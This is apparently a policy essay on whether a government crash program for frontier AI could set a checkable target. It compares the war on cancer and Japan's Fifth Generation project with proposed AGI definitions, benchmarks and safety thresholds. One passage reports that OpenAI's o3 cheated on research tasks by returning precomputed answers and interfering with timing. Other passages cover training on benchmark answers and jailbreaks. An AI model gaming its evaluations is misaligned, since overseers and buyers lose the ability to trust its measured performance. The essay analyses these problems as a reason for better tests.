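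A clear test set in 1971 would have shown the lack of progress sooner, but it probably would not have produced a cure. Scientists did not yet understand how normal cells become cancerous, and much of the money went to research on that question. A strict target for reducing cancer deaths might even have slowed this research by moving money from basic biology to treatments that could be tested quickly. The program looks much better as a long-term investment in research than as a crash program, and Sarewitz and Nelson would have told Nixon to describe it that way.

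### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is the closest of the six to frontier AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched it in 1982 to develop a new generation of computers that would reason with knowledge. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits.

*Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), from JIPDEC, a government-supported computing center, starts with the needs of Japanese society in the 1990s. The planners expected the new computers to raise productivity in farming, fishing and services, save energy, help care for an aging population and meet international competition. The computers would understand speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, learn, draw inferences and make sense of vague requests. Ideally, they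 would also write their own programs from a user's description. The plans included some numerical targets, such as 90 percent accuracy in translation between languages, but no one could have tested a computer for its contribution to an aging society.

#### How the goals changed

MITI gave the work to a new institute, ICOT, staffed largely by engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies. According to its own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the project had three stages. Researchers planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, and the budget depended on what they had achieved. This was a sensible way to direct uncertain research because it let them learn before committing.

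In practice the project narrowed. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* describes its goals as tools for processing knowledge, computers with many processors working in parallel, and a language based on logic programming to connect the two. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Talking to the public in everyday language had become a possible later use.

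The narrower project had a measurable target. Its machine should perform 100 million logical inferences a second, where an inference is one step of reasoning from a rule. Some other promises shrank. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a complaint that the Japanese had first spoken of a machine with 1,000 parallel processors but had so far built one with 64.

By the summer of 1992 the machines had reached the speed target. But a New York Times story from that June, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had cost $400 million, missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

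The speed target was flawed because it was a fixed number with no comparison group, which the placebo-controlled vaccine trials had. Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept getting faster. Warren says in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that commercial processors had already matched or overtaken ICOT's earlier single-processor machines, and that commercial parallel computers might come close to its newest ones if they ran the same software. ICOT met its speed target, but a company choosing a computer in 1992 had little reason to buy one of its machines.

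#### Who judged the project?

ICOT held an evaluation workshop in Tokyo on June 3, 1992. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the meeting was closed so that people could speak freely. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the director of ICOT's research center, chaired it. Ten invited foreign researchers each had ten minutes to give their views, and members of a separate MITI evaluation group attended. The 1981 report lists one member of that group, Hozumi Tanaka, on one of the committees that planned the project.

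Most of the foreign guests worked on logic programming. Shapiro (1992), one of the ten, called them the "Logic Programming Mafia" and compared the meeting to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials attending. Speaker after speaker praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. Shapiro did the same, and suggested that ICOT offer about 50 research grants of ¥10 million a year to groups around the world. The guests knew the subject well, but their field would gain from a favorable assessment.

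In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) admitted following the project with sympathy from the start and explained how much the verdict depended on the choice of test.

| Way of judging | Question | Bibel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's | How many of the 1981 targets did the project meet? | All the core ones, though it dropped some lesser topics |
| The journalist's | Did it live up to public expectations? | The press was unfavorable, because expectations had been exaggerated |
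| The economist's | What has it done for the economy? | A total failure so far, with an impact close to zero |
| The scientist's | What changed that would not have changed without it? | An outstanding success |

Bibel thought a checklist was nearly meaningless for basic research and preferred the scientist's question of what would have happened if Japan had never started the project. That question is a good one because it includes the comparison that the speed target lacked. But nobody could observe what would have happened, so an evaluator who chose this test had a lot of room to reach a welcome answer.

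According to Shapiro, the project's supporters had hoped to prove that logic programming was better than other approaches, and to see commercial products on the way, but ICOT had shown only that logic programming was practical. He blamed this partly on ICOT writing the applications itself, in an artificial setting, when people who needed them should have written them.

The best-supported benefits are ones that the speed target did not measure. Tick (1992), who had worked at the institute, credits it in *ICOT Evaluation Report* with training a generation of computer scientists, producing an unusual number of PhDs and getting engineers from rival companies to talk to one another. Even the critical New York Times story mentions the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

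Four years later, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) gave another account of the project's goal. In *Japan's technology policy*, they write that the project never aimed to improve Japan's industrial competitiveness. They describe it as basic research for the benefit of the international community, and by that standard they call it a success. The 1981 report does promise such benefits, but it also says that the project would help Japan's computer industry, meet international competition and give the country bargaining power. ICOT did do basic research, as Nakamura and Shibuya say, but competitiveness was also one of the project's goals.

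This would matter less if MITI had decided at the start which kind of project it was running. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens advised funders not to confuse basic research with advanced development, or the criteria for judging one with those for judging the other. Haridi and Sundström thought that with ten years and borrowed staff, ICOT could not maximize both scientific and industrial results. The original plan was loose enough for supporters of each goal to believe that the project was for them.

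A firmer test, such as requiring the machines to beat the best commercial computers at some useful task, would have exposed the problem with ICOT's special hardware earlier, perhaps at the end of the first or second stage. It would not have made spoken conversation with computers possible in 1992, because researchers did not know how to do that. The methods that eventually worked learned from huge amounts of data rather than using logic programming. A contract that paid only for a conversational computer would probably have attracted no bidders or never paid out.

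### Do vague goals cause failure?

The two programs with the vaguest goals, the war on cancer and the Fifth Generation, have the most disputed records. The vague goals may not be the cause, because both programs also faced very hard problems, and hard problems are difficult to define. People could describe a Moon landing precisely in 1961 because they already understood rockets and orbits, but nobody understood cancer or intelligence that well.

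A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and programs solve 80 percent of the easy problems and 20 percent of the hard ones, with or without a clear test. Suppose also that 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones have a clear test. The programs with clear tests then succeed 64 + 4 = 68 times out of 100, and those without succeed 16 + 16 = 32 times. An observer would wrongly conclude that a clear test more than doubles the chance of success.

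Comparing programs of similar difficulty avoids this mistake. Fusion ignition and missile defense were both very hard and had fairly clear criteria, but fusion ignition came ten years late and missile defense failed. The atomic bomb was also very hard and had no product profile, yet it took three years. This suggests that difficulty, money and the state of the science matter more than the clarity of the test, though three cases are too few to be sure. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember a successful program's goal as clearer than it seemed at the time.

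The comparison also puts programs with vague goals at a disadvantage. Without a test, people can't agree that a program has succeeded, so its record will look poor or disputed even if it does a lot of good. The Fifth Generation was a success by two of Bibel's four standards, a disappointment by one and a failure by another. American farm research has a clearer record, although it had no single target and federal and state governments shared control of it. Mowery and colleagues report that every study of its returns found them to be high. But it was not a crash program, and economists could measure its value afterward in crops and prices.

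The case for requiring a test in advance is therefore much stronger for pull funding, where a company earns nothing if it fails. None of the six programs put its developers in that position. The Army could replace the plutonium gun with implosion, and ICOT could plan its second stage after finishing its first, because the developers were paid either way.

That freedom depends on the state knowing enough to direct the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, had many of the world's best physicists advising him on which methods to continue. Stevens wanted funders of basic research to be able to tell negative results from incompetence, which they cannot do from a milestone schedule alone. An agency without that ability may keep paying for a hopeless approach, or drop a good one after its first bad year.

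Success also depends on who will use the result. The Army itself would decide whether the bomb was acceptable, but MITI was paying for computers that other people would have to choose. The ministry could revise its targets at each stage, but it couldn't change what those people wanted, and by backing logic programming it committed the project to one assumption about what that would be.

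## Is there an agreed target for frontier AI?

American officials and advocates have proposed several targets for frontier AI but have not agreed on one, and none specifies what a company would have to deliver to get paid. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. AI could match people years before it exceeds them, and it could do most of these tasks years before it can do all of them.

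If a contract pays only for results, an outsider has to be able to check whether the target has been met, and the result has to be worth the money.

### Matching people or surpassing them

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November. The Commission also asked Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which raises the question of whether its definition of AGI would work in a contract.

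The Commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." If a company delivered a model as good as a typical lawyer, translator or programmer, but worse than the best of each, it could demand payment because the model meets the first half of this definition, and the government could refuse because the model fails the second.

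The words "every task" would also make the test almost impossible to pass. If a model had a 99.5 percent chance of beating the best human at each of 1,000 tasks, and the results were independent, its chance of winning all 1,000 would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. An official who didn't want to pay could nearly always find a task the model had failed.

### AI research at ten times the speed

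Sebastien Laye's proposal in the Washington Examiner is much closer to a usable test. Laye wanted the government to define and test for "AIR-10", an automated AI researcher that compresses ten years of progress into one. The term comes from a forecasting workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. Laye was certain that a program like OWS could produce such a system within a year.

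AIR-10 has the advantage of naming one activity and one number. But a tenfold speed-up is harder to reach than it sounds, because any step the AI cannot hurry soon holds up the rest. If the AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

An AI that did 90 percent of the work instantly would speed it up exactly tenfold. One that did 95 percent would have to do it 19 times faster than people to reach the same speed-up. If researchers spent a fifth of their time waiting for experiments that no AI could shorten, AI could speed up their work at most fivefold. A company could run more experiments at once by buying more chips, so the contract would have to specify whether the resulting progress counted.

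The government would also need to know how fast research would have gone without the AI. In a vaccine trial, the placebo group provides the equivalent baseline. Becker and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for programming in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 developers. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

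AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to current models. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason not to test AIR-10 by asking researchers how much time they save. The experiment has also become harder to repeat, because better tools make it harder to keep a comparison group. METR, the research group that ran it, announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design, partly because many developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI.

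Measuring AI's effect on a whole laboratory would be even harder, because there is no identical laboratory working without AI to compare it with. "Ten years of progress" also needs a unit of progress, and a tenfold speed-up does not define one.

### Several moonshots, no definition

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a proposal addressed to the president by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), recommends several "moonshot" programs at once. SCSP, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argues that the country can afford more than one because AGI does not depend purely on hardware. One program would build a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general, as in Operation Warp Speed. A steering committee would spend six months getting the programs started.

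SCSP copies the organization of OWS but has no equivalent of the FDA's standard. It does not define AGI or choose a level for the programs to reach, though it expects "the next level" within the year and notes that "virtuoso" levels have not arrived. It compares the United States with China on measures such as private investment and the numbers of language models, patents and publications. A company could increase most of these without building a more capable model.

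The cluster itself would be easy to specify. Inspectors could count its chips and measure its power supply, and the government could pay for it on delivery. But there would still be no agreement on what the cluster had to do.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A national program to build such an intellect would have an ambitious target.

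The order defines artificial intelligence only by adopting the existing legal definition in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition has no minimum level of performance, so an email filter that learns to recognize spam would qualify.

Existing contracts keep their wording, but the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, expects the new term to appear in requests for bids and other procurement documents. If an agency requested "Super Intelligence" as the order defines it, a bidder could meet that definition with a spam filter.

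The definition may change. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of the new term. In early December, Giella still gave the old definition and found both terms on agency websites. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

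Not everyone wants the government to pursue superintelligence. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan to prohibit it by two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Disagreement about whether to build superintelligence at all is more basic than disagreement about how to define it, and Operation Warp Speed had no equivalent, since nobody in 2020 was proposing to ban a working COVID-19 vaccine.

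#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its task is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

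*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that this gave it 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other technology with military uses, and risks in "model control and accountability". None of these topics is a target for what AI should be able to do.

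The Force's members may struggle to agree on a target. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the Force must reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

"Continues to lead" would work poorly as a condition for payment in a contract. It doesn't specify whether the lead is in the best single model, the number of users or the supply of chips, and the country could be ahead on one and behind on another. It also depends on what Chinese companies do. An American company could build a much better model and lose its payment because a Chinese rival had built an even better one, or do nothing and be paid because the rival had run into problems.

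### A contract that used AGI as a trigger

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when a nonprofit board controlled the company, and received a license to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board would decide when the company had reached it. The purpose of the exclusion was to keep an investor from owning such a powerful technology.

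Success under this arrangement would end Microsoft's rights, whereas a prize pays someone for succeeding. But like a prize, the arrangement needed a test, because a great deal of money depended on whether success had been achieved.

The charter's definition is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and a model might meet one of these standards but not another. OpenAI, which would judge whether the definition had been met, also had a financial interest in the result. It was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent, and would benefit from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration or none.

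In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "capability" to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that this profit test applied to a second trigger, "sufficient AGI", which required Microsoft's approval, and that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI under the company's charter.

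The $100 billion figure is less precise than it looks, because a system can be capable of earning that much without having earned it. Someone would have had to forecast the profits at a time when OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Profit also doesn't measure generality. A specialized model that designed very successful drugs might pass, and a far more general model might fail because competition had forced its price down to its cost.

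In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. They did not announce who would sit on the panel or publish the definition it would use. They also made the decision less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Confirmation by the panel would still end the revenue payments, and could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

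Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed. In April they announced new terms that no longer tied the end of OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its license until 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive.

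The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through more cloud providers, so the episode does not prove that nobody can define AGI for a contract. But Microsoft and OpenAI knew the technology far better than a procurement officer would, and they had about seven years and strong financial reasons to get the clause right. They tried a definition in words, then a profit figure, then a panel, and finally chose fixed dates.

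### Two attempts to measure AGI

Researchers have tried to replace the single word with a scale. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), the paper from which SCSP took its levels, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Above "no AI" there are five levels:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
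| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT "emerging" and no general system "competent".

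The levels would fix one fault in the Commission's definition, because a contract could use them to specify either median or best human performance. The contract would still need a test, since Morris and colleagues described what a good benchmark should be like but did not build one. They also left open which tasks it should include and how many a system had to pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues went further in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 is AGI.

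| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These models are old, but the table shows how a payment based on the total score could go wrong. If a contract had paid for a score of 80, a company could have raised GPT-5 from 57 to exactly 80 by perfecting its working memory, vision, hearing and speed. The model would still have stored no long-term memories, so it would have forgotten its users and its own mistakes from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn about a model that scores 90 but has a form of amnesia.

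Multiplying the scores, as Almudi and colleagues suggest for choosing technologies, would prevent this, but GPT-5 would then have scored zero overall because at least one of its individual scores was zero. The equal weights are also a choice. A government that cared mostly about scientific discovery would probably give reasoning more weight than speed.

The paper's standard also differs in kind from the Commission's. A model that matched an educated adult at everything would be AGI by the paper's standard, but it would not surpass "the sharpest human minds" at anything. A model better than every living mathematician would still get no more than ten points for mathematics, so it could be enormously valuable without being AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from superintelligence and from AI that can do AI research by itself, which avoids some of the confusion in the official proposals,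 but a government would still have to decide which of these it wanted.

### Why benchmarks make poor long-term targets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score could serve as a target, since it is the same kind of plain number that a vaccine trial gives, but models improve so quickly and unpredictably that a sensible pass mark can be far too low within a year or two.

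In November 2024, for example, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems that could take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best models solved less than 2 percent. Benjamin Todd, a writer who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 percent by September 2026, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). A government prize for reaching 32 percent would have paid for something companies were going to do anyway.

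Easily beating a pass mark is not always a problem. Pfizer's vaccine far exceeded the FDA's minimum, and nobody thought the test was flawed, because the government wanted to prevent illness. But no one wants the answers to FrontierMath for their own sake, since the people who wrote the problems already have them, so the score is valuable only as a sign that the model can solve other problems.

That inference is often weak. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Many were meant to measure concepts with no settled definition, such as reasoning, and only 16 percent came with statistical tests for comparing models. The FDA, by contrast, had required a confidence interval as well as an estimate.

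#### Training to the test

Models can also do well on a benchmark because they have already seen it. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI gave this as one reason for dropping the benchmark, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. It found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. It also examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that could reject correct code.

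That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A programmer who always wrote correct code might therefore score as low as 84 percent. If a contract had required 90 percent, a company might have found it easier to reach that score by training its model on the answers than by making the model better at programming.

Without cheating, a company can raise its score by entering many times and reporting its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. The FDA guarded against the same problem by requiring stronger evidence from companies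 that checked their trial results more than once.

A model may also tamper with its own test, which a vaccine cannot do. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. One task was to make a program faster. o3 instead found the answer that the grading software had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the timing. Such cheating would be a particular problem for Laye's proposal, where the product to be tested is a skilled AI researcher.

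Secret tests help with some of this. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to resemble a well-known public set. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about as well as before, so memorizing the public set did not explain most of their success. A government could pay for new problems just before each test.

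The company would then have to invest without knowing how hard the problems would be, and trust whoever wrote them. Pfizer accepted a similar risk when it tied its payment to the FDA's decision. But the FDA had decades of experience and a published standard, and it took no money from Pfizer to create the trial's endpoint. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a record score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and solutions, and Epoch AI withheld some problems to check its results. Even with these safeguards, a buyer would not want the seller to own the test used to judge its model.

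### The measures that developers already use

AI companies have made very fast progress without an agreed definition of AGI. They guide their work with at least three kinds of measure, and a government could in principle put any of them in a contract.

Training loss is the most precise candidate. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Few crash programs have had such a good measure of progress. But no official wants a lower loss for its own sake, and companies' figures are not directly comparable because they depend on which text the developer uses and how it splits the text into pieces. Much of a model's usefulness also comes from later training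 to follow instructions and solve problems, which does not have to lower the loss.

Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Raising its capability by one unit brings the score to 73 percent. But a model three units above the difficulty scores 95 percent, and another unit adds only 3 points, so a benchmark stops being informative as models approach full marks. An index can remain informative because its operators add harder benchmarks and link them to the older ones using models tested on both.

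An index is the best existing measure for a contract on general ability. A government could offer to pay for a model that scored a set number of points above the best one available on the day it signed, and no single benchmark would decide the result. But the units are arbitrary, so officials would have trouble saying what ten more points were worth. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, including their bias toward mathematics, programming and other subjects that are easy to grade. A company could raise its model's score without making the model more useful to a hospital or a tax office.

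Revenue avoids that problem, because customers decide what is useful and pay for it. It has also grown faster than expected. Todd notes that skilled forecasters predicted OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But a government has little reason to offer a prize for revenue, which already rewards the company that earns it. If the government is also a large customer, it can raise the figure just by buying more.

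The strongest case for these measures is that models better at mathematics and programming are usually better at other intellectual work too, so a government that paid for a higher index score would probably get some of what it wanted. That may be enough for a government that simply wants more capable AI soon. But the officials and advocates above also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and they wanted models that served national security and stayed out of foreign hands. Every company could raise its index score and its revenue in a year when China caught up or a foreign spy stole the best model.

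## Is there a safety standard or capability limit that a contract could cite?

A government that cannot define AGI could still tell companies how safe a model must be, or how capable it may become, and leave the rest to them. By December 2026, no American agency had published a threshold for either. Companies have written their own limits, and a contract could cite some narrower requirements, such as protection against theft.

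An AI contract may not need to include a numerical threshold. Pfizer's contract tied payment to the FDA's decision, and an AI contract could work the same way if an agency made decisions that a company could predict.

### Who could play the FDA's part?

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On June 2 President Trump signed a much weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. The order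 also disclaims any mandatory licensing.

The order does call for a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests, when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". But this threshold only determines which models officials want to examine. The order does not specify what they should find before a company releases a model. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never reach the threshold.

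The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of a regulator's work. It evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the June order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the standards agency that houses CAISI. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

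The administration finished the details of the voluntary arrangement in early August. It planned to show them only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The details were still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

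The government could still cite a secret standard in a contract, since it regularly signs classified ones. But a company outside the process could not prepare a bid, and the public could not tell whether officials had relaxed the standard for a company they favored. The FDA's published rule made such favoritism difficult in October 2020.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

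The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic said the concern was reported methods of "jailbreaking" its models, or getting around their safeguards against misuse. A Commerce official later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

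On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Fox Business could not establish what changes or assurances had persuaded the officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

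OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had also concluded, earlier, that a program described as voluntary was working as a licensing system.

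In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators accept that the security concerns behind the officials' action may have been real, but complain about the lack of a standard. They ask how the administration tells an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw, and either one from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Users find ways around the safeguards of almost every model, so without these distinctions officials could justify withdrawing nearly any model.

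A company whose payment depended on this kind of approval would have trouble pricing the risk, because it could build exactly what the government wanted and still be refused for an unwritten reason. The Pentagon's separate court fight with Anthropic also gave critics grounds to suspect that a company's politics might affect approval. A sensible bidder would ask for a much larger prize or money up front.

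### Rules about process

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. For each risk, they must define levels in advance, explain which levels are acceptable, and go ahead only if the model's risks are at acceptable levels. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the Act.

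A contract could require a company to follow the code, and an auditor could check that the company had written down its levels and run the tests. But the developer chooses the levels, so two companies could both comply even if one accepted ten times as much risk as the other. This is typical of AI rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American states and foreign governments repeatedly require developers to write and update a safety framework.

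The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, precisely defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. It defines acceptable safety much more loosely, requiring that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

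Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities for an event that has never happened. The bill would have developers name their own risk thresholds. It would also license outside organizations to assess the largest developers, but those organizations would propose their own benchmarks too.

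### Standards that companies set for themselves

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers often state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. These capability thresholds are the closest thing frontier AI has to published limits. The FDA decides whether a company's vaccine meets its standard, whereas an AI company usually tests its own model and decides what the results mean.

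Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

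Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. On November 10 the company said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast is cautious, but a forecast would be a poor contract term because a company that would lose money by crossing the threshold would have a reason to predict slower progress.

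Outsiders can check only some of this. METR examined internal data that autumn and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

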